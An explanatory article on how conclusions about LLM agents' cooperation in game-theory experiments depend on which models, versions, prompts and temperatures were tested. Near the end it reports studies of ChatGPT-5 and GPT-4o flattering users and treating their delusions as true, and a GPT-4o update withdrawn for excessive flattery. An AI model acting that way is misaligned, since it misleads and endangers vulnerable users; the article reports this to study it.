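# How conclusions about AI social behaviour depend on which models were tested

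## What is a study generalising from when it says how AI agents behave?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. Well-known examples are GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The company or laboratory that trains a model is called its developer, or in some papers its provider. Since about 2023, researchers in computer science, economics and psychology have been putting these models in groups to bargain, divide resources, trade in simulated markets or agree on a name for something. Some of these researchers want to know how AI systems will treat each other once they act on people's behalf, while others use the models as cheap substitutes for people.

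Most studies of how AI agents behave test a few models and then draw a conclusion about "LLM agents" in general. To judge that generalisation, a reader has to know exactly what the researchers tested and which systems the conclusion is meant to cover, and both are harder to establish than they seem.

### How a multi-agent experiment works

On its own, a model only returns text. To make it act, somebody has to write a program around it, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness writes the prompt (the text the model receives), reads the reply, turns it into an action and calls the model again, with no human in between. An LLM agent is the model and the harness together.

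Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) describe in *ODD+LLM* how a single action comes about. The harness assembles a text from standing instructions (the system prompt), perhaps a persona, part of what has happened so far, a description of the present situation, and an instruction on the form of the answer. The model then produces a reply through a partly random process. The harness searches that reply for a move, and if it finds none, it may ask again or enter a default. A default can be mistaken for the model's own choice. The second version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) withdrew its entire strategic profile of one model, Kimi K2, because the records had not separated the model's choices from values that the harness had filled in.

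For example, in Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, each prompt contains the rules, a history of all earlier moves and a query for the player's choice in the current round. Under the rules, each player picks Option J or Option F in each of ten rounds, and each combination of picks earns a stated number of points. Two agents answer separately. The harness then works out the points, adds the round to both histories and sends the next pair of prompts. The letters replace "cooperate" and "defect" so that the words do not influence a model's choice.

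The game behind those letters is the prisoner's dilemma. Its usual payoffs are these, with the row player's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores more points whatever the partner does: 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Yet if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Repeating the game changes the incentives, since a partner can punish a defection in the next round. If both players know which round is the last, however, standard theory predicts that they will defect in every round. In a ten-round game, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both defect then. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.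 Economists call this argument backward induction. Experimenters usually summarise play by the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which an agent cooperates.

The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In the version that *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) gives to models, four players start with 100 points each and decide how many to contribute to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a fixed factor *m* and divides it equally among all four. A player who contributes *c* therefore ends with 100 − *c* + (*m*/4) × (total contributions). If *m* is 2 and everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 200 points. If one player keeps the 100 points and the others give all of theirs, the free rider ends with 250 and the rest with 150. If nobody gives, everyone stays at 100. The fraction *m*/4, called the marginal per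 capita return, is what a contributor gets back from each point contributed. The dilemma exists as long as this fraction is below 1, so that contributors lose points by giving, and above 1/4, so that giving raises the group's total.

### What counts as one model

A name like "GPT" or "Claude" refers to a family of models. The developer usually offers several size tiers within the family, from a large flagship to smaller, cheaper models with labels such as mini, nano, flash or lite, and releases new versions every few months. A snapshot is one dated, fixed version. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which tests models as referees of scientific papers, lists GPT-5.4 with the date 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.4-mini with 17 March 2026, so it uses two snapshots from different tiers of the same family. The current version of *LLM-REVal* (2025), on the same subject, identifies one of its reviewer models as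 gpt-5.5-2026-04-24 but gives the other two only as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro. A developer could in principle keep those two names while changing the models behind them.

Even a fixed snapshot can give different answers to the same prompt. The model assigns a score *z* to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). *T* is the sampling temperature, which the experimenter usually sets. Suppose the reply is a single letter, either J (meaning "cooperate") or F, and that at *T* = 1 the model gives J a chance of 80 per cent and F a chance of 20 per cent, odds of 4 to 1. At *T* = 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, or 94 per cent for J, and as *T* approaches zero the chance of J approaches 100 per cent. The measured cooperation rate could therefore be about 80, 94 or nearly 100 per cent, depending only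 on the temperature. Affonso used a temperature of 1, and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* used 0. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that 12 did not report a temperature.

Because of this randomness, researchers repeat the experiment. One complete execution, from the first prompt to the last round, is called a run. Researchers should count runs rather than decisions, because the agents in a run react to each other and their decisions are not separate pieces of evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a small variation in one agent's output can cascade through everything that follows. A study can contain far more decisions than runs. In one design of *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), two models share the six seats at a table and play a collective-risk game, in which a group that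 pays too little into a common fund may lose what its members kept. That design yielded 90,000 decisions from 1,500 games, using five models.

### Four kinds of claim

A team might have one model snapshot play 400 one-round prisoner's dilemmas against a scripted partner and find that it cooperates in 60 per cent of them. The team could report this result in at least four ways.

A team observes that a particular model did X. To support that claim, it has to specify the model snapshot, prompt and temperature, and run the model enough times. With 400 independent runs, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, which is precise enough for most purposes.

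A single well-documented case proves that some models do X, and results from later models can't refute it. This is a weak claim, but it is sometimes sufficient. For example, someone who wants to know whether LLM agents are capable of fixing prices together needs only one clear example, not a survey of models.

Generalising becomes harder when a study claims that "models of this class do X". The class might be one developer's models, or large models, or reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. To support such a claim, a team needs to test several members of the class that differ in other respects, as well as models outside the class for comparison. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tests models of increasing size, but all of them belong to one family. A pattern that appears as size increases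 might hold across families or only within that one. Finding out requires a comparison across families, which the paper recommends in its limitations section.

The most common wording, "LLM agents do X", is also the least clear, because it has no quantifier. A reader cannot tell whether the writer means all models, most models, the typical model or the ones that happened to be on hand. Linguists call such sentences generics, and they can be true despite exceptions, just as "dogs bark" is true even if one dog is silent. This makes the claim hard to refute and easy to quote. In their chapter on strategic games, van Duijn and colleagues say that LLMs are "surprisingly cooperative" where the game rewards self-interest. The first study they describe in support tested three models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, and they make an exception for one of them. The same textbook is more careful when it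 discusses whether polite prompts improve a model's answers, where it warns against treating any single effect as a property of LLMs in general.

As the team moves from the first wording to the fourth, the sentence applies to more systems but the data stay the same, so more evidence is missing.

### Claims about people

A study can also generalise from models to people. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of LLM research in psychology, Lin (2027) separates studies by their target. Behavioural characterisation describes what a model does under given prompts and tasks. Human simulation tests how closely the model's behaviour matches data from a specified group of people. Cognitive modelling treats the processes inside the model as informative about human thought. Each step requires stronger evidence than the one before. For simulation, the model has to reproduce the relevant human distributions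 or experimental effects, and the match has to survive changes of prompt format, task design and comparison group that don't alter what is being studied.

The same game can serve either purpose, so the two are easy to confuse. Affonso uses the prisoner's dilemma to study how models from different developers behave as economic agents. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to test whether an LLM's behaviour stays human-like over repeated rounds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares twelve models with human results in several games.

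The same result can be good evidence about AI systems and worthless as evidence about people. A model that behaves nothing like a person fails as a simulation, but its behaviour is still a valid observation of an AI system. When two models give different predictions of what a human group would do, at least one is wrong about the humans, though both results are facts about the models. Conclusions about people therefore depend both on which model was tested and on how closely its behaviour matches theirs.

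Some researchers set limits on what these studies can show. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of conflict in a repeated security dilemma, says that LLM agents are not human decision-makers and that their behaviour reflects training data, architecture, instructions and prompts. It recommends using such experiments to test intuitions and generate hypotheses. Wu and colleagues would limit simulations to broad collective patterns wherever the agents vary less than people do. Seven of the 21 studies they reviewed had no human data for comparison.

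### The models tested and the models meant

A study has internal validity if its manipulation really caused the observed change, and external validity if its finding holds beyond that study. A team that compares two prompts on one snapshot, at one temperature, with hundreds of runs each, can be quite sure that the prompt made the difference under those conditions, but not that it would under others. Lin writes that the external validity of LLM findings needs testing on other prompts, tasks, model families and versions and, in simulation research, against the human population in question. He notes that a finding about GPT-4 does not automatically carry over to Llama or Claude, since developers train their models on different material and with different objectives.

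The set of models that a conclusion is meant to cover is its target population. Authors seldom state it. It could be every LLM in existence, the models that businesses now run as agents, the strongest models of the day, or models that nobody has built yet. A reader worried about AI agents in future markets is concerned with models that don't exist yet, which no experimenter can sample. Even for existing models, there is no full list from which to draw a random sample, so researchers test the ones they can access and afford. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* at least gives its selection rules: each model had to handle a full conference paper, be available through a stable interface, and help to cover both flagship and small versions. Rules like these tell a reader what the sample leaves out, but they do not make it representative.

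Running the same model more times does not help with this. Lin argues that repeated answers from one model are not like answers from different people, because they all come from the same trained network. Treating them as independent participants inflates the sample size and makes the interval too narrow. The five-point margin in the imagined experiment above applies only to one model snapshot under one prompt. To get a margin for models in general, a statistician would have to treat the models themselves as a sample (technically, as a random effect).

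The sample of models in a study is usually small. Affonso describes earlier game studies as testing three to seven models, typically from one or two developers, and he tested 25 in response. Of the 21 social simulation studies in the appendix to Wu and colleagues' review, five name a single model and 18 name four or fewer, with a median of three across all 21. Seven used only OpenAI models, and one outlier tested 15 models. The number of agents in a simulation doesn't indicate how many models were tested. One of these simulations had 100 to 300 agents, all running on GPT-3.5, and another had about a million, with Llama 3 8B as the main model.

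Neighbouring fields also rely heavily on a few models. Of the 108 papers on LLM agents covered by *From Language to Action* (2025), about 55 used GPT-4 or a variant and about 23 used GPT-3.5. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) examined eight simulation studies and found that most relied on proprietary models such as these two. *Large Language Models and Empathy* (Sorin, Brin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies from 2023, half of which evaluated only ChatGPT-3.5.

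These reviews lean towards older, much-cited work, and later studies have tested more models. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* has five, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures* seven, and the comparison with human distributions twelve. But the older papers shaped the general statements now in circulation, and 13 of the 21 studies in the review by Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5. By 2026 researchers were testing GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. How much the reliance on a few older models matters depends on how differently models behave on the same task.

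## How far apart are different models in the same game?

The simplest way to find out how much models differ is to keep the game and prompts fixed and change only the model. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) did this with three models in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, and Affonso did it with 25. Both studies found wide gaps in cooperation. The size of the gaps depends on the measure, the partners each model faced and, with only a few runs per model, chance.

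### The donor game

Vallinder and Hughes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which their developers have long since replaced. In each run, twelve agents using the same model each start with 10 units of a resource and play twelve rounds. In every round, the harness pairs the agents and makes one of each pair the donor. The donor chooses how many units to give, and the recipient gets twice that number. Agents alternate between donor and recipient from one round to the next. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never give anything back to its donor.

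Giving therefore benefits a donor only if other agents reward it, which is called indirect reciprocity. This requires donors to know something about a recipient's reputation. The harness shows each donor what share of its units the recipient gave away in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. The earlier steps matter because an agent that gave little may be stingy, or may have been refusing to reward a stingy partner.

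After the last round, the harness keeps only the six agents with the most units. It creates six new agents, shows them the survivors' strategies and scores, and asks each to write its own strategy. The new population plays the game again. Each run lasts ten generations, and Vallinder and Hughes did five runs per model.

The researchers measured cooperation by the average number of units that agents held at the end. If nobody ever gives, the average stays at 10. If everybody always gives everything, it is 15 after the first round and doubles in each of the remaining eleven, reaching 30,720. The Claude societies on average grew more cooperative over the generations, while the GPT-4o societies became less cooperative in all five runs. Gemini gained little overall, and several of its runs improved for a while and then collapsed. In *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*,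 an interview with the two researchers on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host put the results at 3,000 to 5,000 units for Claude, a few hundred for Gemini and almost no growth for GPT-4o.

These totals exaggerate the differences in generosity, because gifts compound. If every agent always gives away 20 per cent of what it holds, the average holding after twelve rounds is 37 units. At 50 per cent it is 394, and at 80 per cent it is about 5,400, so a society that gives four times as large a share ends up roughly 145 times as rich.

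In a second version of the game, donors could also punish recipients by spending some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. The Claude societies ended up richer than they did without this option, the GPT-4o societies changed little, and the Gemini societies became much poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 per cent and Claude agents in 0.06 per cent. Five runs contain about 7,200 encounters, so the Claude agents punished about four times. Perhaps the possibility of punishment made them more generous, but with only five runs that differed widely, the improvement could also be due to chance.

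Punishment also did harm in a different game, the public goods game. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf gave groups of four agents the option to punish. Final-round contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison, and the models that spent most on punishment generally had the largest falls. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

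### Three successes in five runs

Three of the five Claude runs produced a cooperative society. The first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of its units in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society ends in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. That is plausible, but even if initial generosity were unrelated to success, the two failures would be the two least generous runs one time in ten.

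Three successes in five runs also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 per cent, so Claude societies might usually fail or almost always succeed. An appendix plots ten more Claude runs with the same settings but does not report how many succeeded.

Vallinder and Hughes write in their discussion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "reliably generates cooperative communities", but in their results section they say that its success is not guaranteed. The shorter conference version, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2025), omits "reliably" and describes an "overall trend" towards cooperation, with substantial variance across runs. By then the stronger claim had appeared in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI cooperates better than OpenAI and Google models, study finds*, which described Claude as "consistently developing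 stable cooperation patterns".

Vallinder and Hughes say they falsify the claim that LLMs are "universally capable of evolving human-like cooperative behavior". GPT-4o's cooperation declined in all five runs, which refutes the idea that every model will develop cooperation in this set-up. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is incapable of doing so, though. GPT-4o might have cooperated under a different prompt, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not search widely for prompts.

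Whether GPT-4o did anything wrong is also debatable. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among LLM agents, criticises the donor game experiment for using a finite number of rounds, because cooperation is then not an equilibrium, meaning that a player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Vallinder and Hughes anticipated part of this problem and did not tell the agents the number of rounds. But they did mention a final round in the prompt, and they told each agent to maximise its own units. An agent that keeps everything may be sensibly following that instruction.

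### Selection or rewriting?

Even where Claude's donations rose, the reason is unclear. Generous agents may have done better, survived and passed on their strategies, or Claude may tend to make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one, regardless of which agents survived. In the best run of each model, Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. They left a proper test to future work.

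In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts. When an agent goes bankrupt, the harness replaces it with a copy of a profitable agent, whose prompt the model first rewrites "with variation". Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in a market that fined agents for wrong answers, but fell from 37 to 10 per cent in one that charged them for every token they produced.

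The experiment also included a neutral condition without payments, in which the harness removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random, so no trait gave an agent an advantage. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With ten runs per condition, this increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests), but Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out some bias from the rewriting. If the increase is real, rewriting alone could produce about half of the improvement otherwise attributed to the market.

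The same control, choosing survivors at random, would work in the donor game. If Claude's donations still rose, selection would not be the explanation. Pilgrim and colleagues tested a single model on a different task, so their work does not show which explanation is right for the 2024 result or whether the bias differs between models. Until someone runs that control, the donor game is evidence that the three societies developed differently, but not that Claude agents are better at building norms that reward cooperation.

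The order of the three developers also changes in other evolutionary experiments. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four newer models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He then simulated populations in which successful strategies spread until one attitude took over. He ranks GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of the four, which puts OpenAI first instead of last.

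That reversal depends heavily on the prompt. In populations that began with equal numbers of each attitude, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies took over in 70 per cent of simulations when the model had first criticised and revised its own strategies. The other three models reached between 39 and 47 per cent. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini led by only 53 per cent to 49, and with a prompt that disguised the game as a real-world scenario, it came third. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which covers three other games, Gemini's collective-minded strategies were less cooperative than those of Claude and GPT. Both the models and the games differed between these studies, so none of them contradicts the donor game results, but they do show that the ranking "Claude, then Gemini, then GPT" does not hold generally.

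### Agreement on coordination, disagreement on cooperation

Affonso's study is much broader and tests models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and one game each about a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a crowded bar. The others include auctions, bargaining, trust games and games in which players do best by matching each other's choices.

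Affonso compares how much models differ in each type of game using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across models divided by their mean. It is zero if all models score the same. For coordination it was 0.06, with rates between 0.62 and 0.85. For strategic depth, meaning how many steps ahead a player reasons, it was 0.11. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso gives no coefficient for cooperation, but his published rates imply one of about 0.52.

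He describes the range as a 48-fold divergence. That ratio is sensitive to small changes because it divides by a number close to zero. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated 3 per cent of the time, the divergence would be only 24-fold. The difference of 70 percentage points is a more stable measure. For comparison, he cites an average cooperation rate of about 37 per cent for people in one-round prisoner's dilemmas.

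Affonso proposes that models learn similar logic and mathematics because all developers train on similar text, but treat others differently because each developer then trains that behaviour in its own way. He did not test this, and he grants that this kind of data cannot identify the cause.

Another reason not to separate competence from cooperation too sharply is that one of the five games in the strategic depth category has a faulty benchmark. In Affonso's version, two players each request between $11 and $20, and the lower request wins, with ties split. He gives the equilibrium as both requesting $15. But a player facing a request of $15 would get $14 by asking for $14, and only $7.50 by matching it. The same incentive to undercut continues until both players request $11. A model that scores well against this benchmark is therefore not necessarily reasoning well.

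Cooperation can also depend on competence. Some of the opponents in the study play tit-for-tat, which means they cooperate first and then copy the other player's previous move. Against such an opponent, with the usual payoffs and ten rounds, constant defection earns 14 points and constant cooperation earns 30. The highest possible score is 32, from cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. A model that always defects misses more than half of the points it could have earned against this opponent, so its low cooperation rate may reflect poor adaptation as much as selfishness.

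The agreement on coordination may also be fairly new. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that earlier models did well in games that reward self-interest and less well in games that require coordination.

### Final rounds and responses to defection

One of Affonso's classifications sorts the models by how they cooperate at the end of the game, when a partner can no longer retaliate. Terminal cooperators still cooperate more than half the time in round ten. Strategic exploiters cooperate more than half the time in round nine and less than 10 per cent of the time in round ten. Unconditional defectors cooperate less than 20 per cent of the time throughout.

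Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 per cent of games in round nine but never in the final round, and the contrast with Opus is too large to be chance. GPT-5 Nano never exceeded 3 per cent in any round. Sorting the models into three types is less certain. Opus played 72 cooperation games, which gives its final-round rate a margin of error of about eleven points either way, so the true rate could be below the 50 per cent that defines a terminal cooperator. Several models fit none of the types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 61 to 32 per cent in the last round, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to zero from only 30 per cent. GPT-4.1 fell from 47 to 1.5 per cent, which looks like strategic exploitation but narrowly misses the threshold.

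Affonso uses "terminal" to suggest that these models treat cooperation as valuable in itself. He notes that they may instead not be applying backward induction, and their choices alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

The other classification uses how often a model cooperates after its partner has cooperated and how often it cooperates after its partner has defected. The table gives both rates for six models, with the share of earlier moves in which the partner had cooperated, calculated from Affonso's counts.

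| Model | Overall cooperation (%) | After partner cooperates (%) | After partner defects (%) | Partner had cooperated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | 37 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 31 |

Affonso calls a model a strict reciprocator if it cooperates more than 60 per cent of the time after cooperation and less than 10 per cent after a defection. If the rate after a defection is below 3 per cent, the model counts as a grudge-holder. GPT-4.1 is a grudge-holder by these rules, but he lists it as a strict reciprocator. GPT-5 Nano is an unconditional defector on this classification too. Llama 3.3 70B is the only model that cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation.

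The numbers are not enough to justify calling these models "grudge-holders". Affonso likens them to a player who responds to one defection by defecting for the rest of the game, but a tit-for-tat player, who forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again, would also have a cooperation rate of zero immediately after a defection. Distinguishing the two requires looking at what a model does after a partner who defected has gone back to cooperating.

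### Two designs in one ranking

The most serious problem with Affonso's ranking is that the models did not all face the same opponents. He tested 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, against each other, against themselves and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat or always defecting. He planned five trials for each combination of model, opponent and game. The nine frontier models, which cost far more to run, faced only the fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. He then put all 25 cooperation rates in one list.

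Although each combination was run only once, each frontier model played between 56 and 90 cooperation games, enough to estimate its overall cooperation rate to within six to ten percentage points. One trial per combination is too few to tell how a model treats any particular opponent.

The difference in opponents matters more, because most of these models respond strongly to what their partner does. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72 per cent of the preceding rounds and Haiku 4.5's in 50 per cent. Affonso reports a gap of about 30 points between Anthropic's frontier models and its cheaper Haiku models, and suggests that cooperation increases with a model's capacity. If both models had partners who cooperated half the time, and responded at the rates in the table, Opus would cooperate in about 49 per cent of rounds and Haiku in about 37 per cent, a gap of 12 points.

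That calculation probably overcorrects. A model that cooperates gets more cooperation back from tit-for-tat, so the model itself causes some of the difference in partners' behaviour. The pooled rates are not enough to work out how much of the 30 points comes from the models and how much from the design. A fair test would run the frontier models in the larger design, or compare all 25 models using only their games against the same fixed strategies.

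The trial counts do not add up either. Affonso gives 54,560 trials for the larger design and about 3,300 for the frontier models, or nearly 58,000 in all, but his stated total is 51,906. His model-by-model list matches the stated total, with 47,969 trials in the larger design and 3,937 in the smaller one. The most likely explanation is that 54,560 trials were planned and some games were never played. About 12 per cent of the planned trials would then be missing, too many to be explained by failures to read a model's reply, which he puts below 1 per cent. The number of cooperation games per model in the larger design also varies, from 262 to 616. If the missing games involved particular opponents, even the 16 models did not face quite the same conditions.

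These problems undermine the exact ranking and the comparison between cheap and frontier models, but not the main finding, because the differences remain large within each design. Among the 16 models that played each other, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Among the nine that faced only fixed strategies, it ranged from 23 per cent for GPT-5.3 to 71.5 per cent for Opus 4.6, and the confidence intervals for those two models are more than 30 points apart. Missing games could shift these figures, but hardly enough to close gaps this large.

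Other experiments also found large differences between models. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, a Qwen model cooperated in every round, while a Phi model cooperated in 28 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 50 per cent with changing partners. Bin Tareaf paired each of twelve models with itself, using one set of prompts, and ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times for nearly all of them. Average cooperation ranged from 0 per cent for Qwen3-4B to 100 per cent for Qwen3-8B, two models from the same developer and generation.

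His results also support Affonso's contrast between coordination and cooperation, using different models and a different kind of task. When groups of 24 agents had to settle on a shared name, ten of the twelve models did so in nearly every run. Models can also behave alike at first and diverge later. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, eight of eleven models began by contributing between 40 and 57 per cent of their points. By the tenth round, those eight were contributing between 48 and 99 per cent, a difference that a one-round experiment would not have shown.

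## How long does a result stay true?

A published result can go out of date when developers replace the model or change it without changing its name. Some new releases have behaved very differently from the models they replaced. Changes made under the same name are much harder to confirm than new releases. Of three such cases researchers reported in 2026, at least one was probably a fault in the experiment.

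### New releases

Affonso tested several generations of OpenAI and Google models with the same games and prompts, so his figures can show how cooperation changed from one release to the next. For OpenAI's two cheapest tiers, the cooperation rates were:

| Release | Mini (%) | Nano (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3 | none tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.5 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5 | 6.3 | 1.5 |

Cooperation fell with every release in both the mini and nano tiers. Affonso describes a 33-fold decline from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, comparing these two because they are the smallest models in their families. But nano is a tier below mini, and within the GPT-4.1 release, Nano cooperated 23 percentage points less than Mini. The 33-fold ratio therefore combines a four-fold gap between GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano with an eight-fold decline from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. The decline within the mini tier, 44 percentage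 points, is still very large.

The paper also warns that an organisation upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". This is an arithmetic error. GPT-4o Mini defected 49.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 93.7 per cent, so GPT-5 Mini defected 1.9 times as often.

OpenAI's larger models did not show the same trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o Mini, while GPT-5.3 cooperated only 23 per cent of the time. Affonso takes GPT-5.4's recovery as a sign that cooperation increases with model size within a generation. But the expensive models in his study played only against fixed strategies, so some of the gap between GPT-5.4 and the small GPT-5 models may be due to the difference in opponents.

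Google's models moved in the opposite direction. Within one tier, cooperation rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini was six times as cooperative as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini 3 Flash was nine times as cooperative as GPT-5 Mini, so which company's model looked more cooperative depended on the generation tested.

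Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how cooperative a model is, but the Flash models alone span 48 of the 70 points between the most and least cooperative of his 25 models. Knowing the developer helps predict cooperation within his sample, though a ranking of developers can reverse within two releases.

Anthropic's four frontier models, in contrast, all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time. But behaviour can change even when the average is stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32 per cent of final rounds, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, cooperated in 58.9 per cent.

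The newest models in Affonso's April 2026 paper included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A few months later, Huang (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. In December 2026 the leading public models are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which the research group Epoch AI placed roughly level in November, and Gemini 4. Affonso tested none of these. His results are still evidence about the models of early 2026, but a business cannot use them to tell how cooperative its agents will be in December. Extending the trends would not help much either, because they fell, rose or stayed flat depending on the developer and tier. Affonso designed his set of games for reuse, and running it on the new models is the only reliable way to find out how cooperative they are.

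### When the name stays the same

Besides dated snapshots, a developer may offer an alias, a name that always leads to the current version. The model behind an alias is supposed to change, so a study that uses one may be testing a different model from one week to the next. A change to the model behind a dated snapshot is more serious, because researchers report the date so that others can test the same model.

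A model's answers can change even if its weights, the numbers it learns in training, stay the same. The developer may store the weights at lower precision to save money, edit a hidden system prompt, add a safety filter, or send some requests to another model. Changes like these to how a developer runs a model are called serving changes. The researcher's own software can also fail and record something that the model never produced.

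In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared that year's March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks, as Kaplan (2026) recounts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. When they put the same questions to the same version twice, the answers differed in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases. Changes between versions therefore have to be judged against this background variation. The study shows the danger of citing only "GPT-4", but it doesn't show that a fixed snapshot changed, because it compared two versions of each model.

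OpenAI confirmed that it changed GPT-4o in April 2025. According to the timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), it reversed the update a week later, after users complained that the model flattered them excessively. Any measurement made that week of how readily GPT-4o agrees with people would soon have been out of date.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

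Kirgis and colleagues report a much larger change in ChatGPT-5. In their experiment, the model Kimi K2 plays a trusting user who is drawn to conspiracy theories or shows signs of mania, in a 20-turn conversation with the model under test. Graders then score each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

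The design comes from SpiralBench, a benchmark whose creator tested GPT-5 in mid-August 2025 under the name gpt-5-chat-latest. Kirgis and colleagues ran tests under the same name in early October, using 14 of SpiralBench's opening prompts. On those prompts, harmful behaviour scored about ten times as high as helpful behaviour in August, but helpful behaviour scored higher in October.

They describe the October imbalance as similar in size to the August one. They base this on grades from another GPT-5 model, which judged the conversations from both dates. Their human graders gave the October conversations an average of 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful behaviour, a ratio of only 2.6. There are no human grades for August, so the reversal is better established than its exact size.

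A fault in the experiment is unlikely to explain the shift in ChatGPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the test on GPT-4o, whose scores were about the same in both months. If the simulated user or the judge had changed, GPT-4o's scores should have moved too. GPT-4o showed hardly any helpful behaviour to begin with, so this check could miss a small decline, but not a shift as large as ChatGPT-5's.

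The most likely explanation is a routine update. According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind the name can change. Kirgis and colleagues write that behaviour can differ dramatically even if the model and version remain the same, but their data show only that the name remained the same.

The way the model is served may also have changed, which could have a large effect. GPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behaviour when the researchers used the application programming interface (API), which lets software access the model, and 7.4 when they used the ChatGPT website. If OpenAI used the same weights for both, as the researchers assume from its documentation, something outside the model caused most of that difference.

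### Exact zeros

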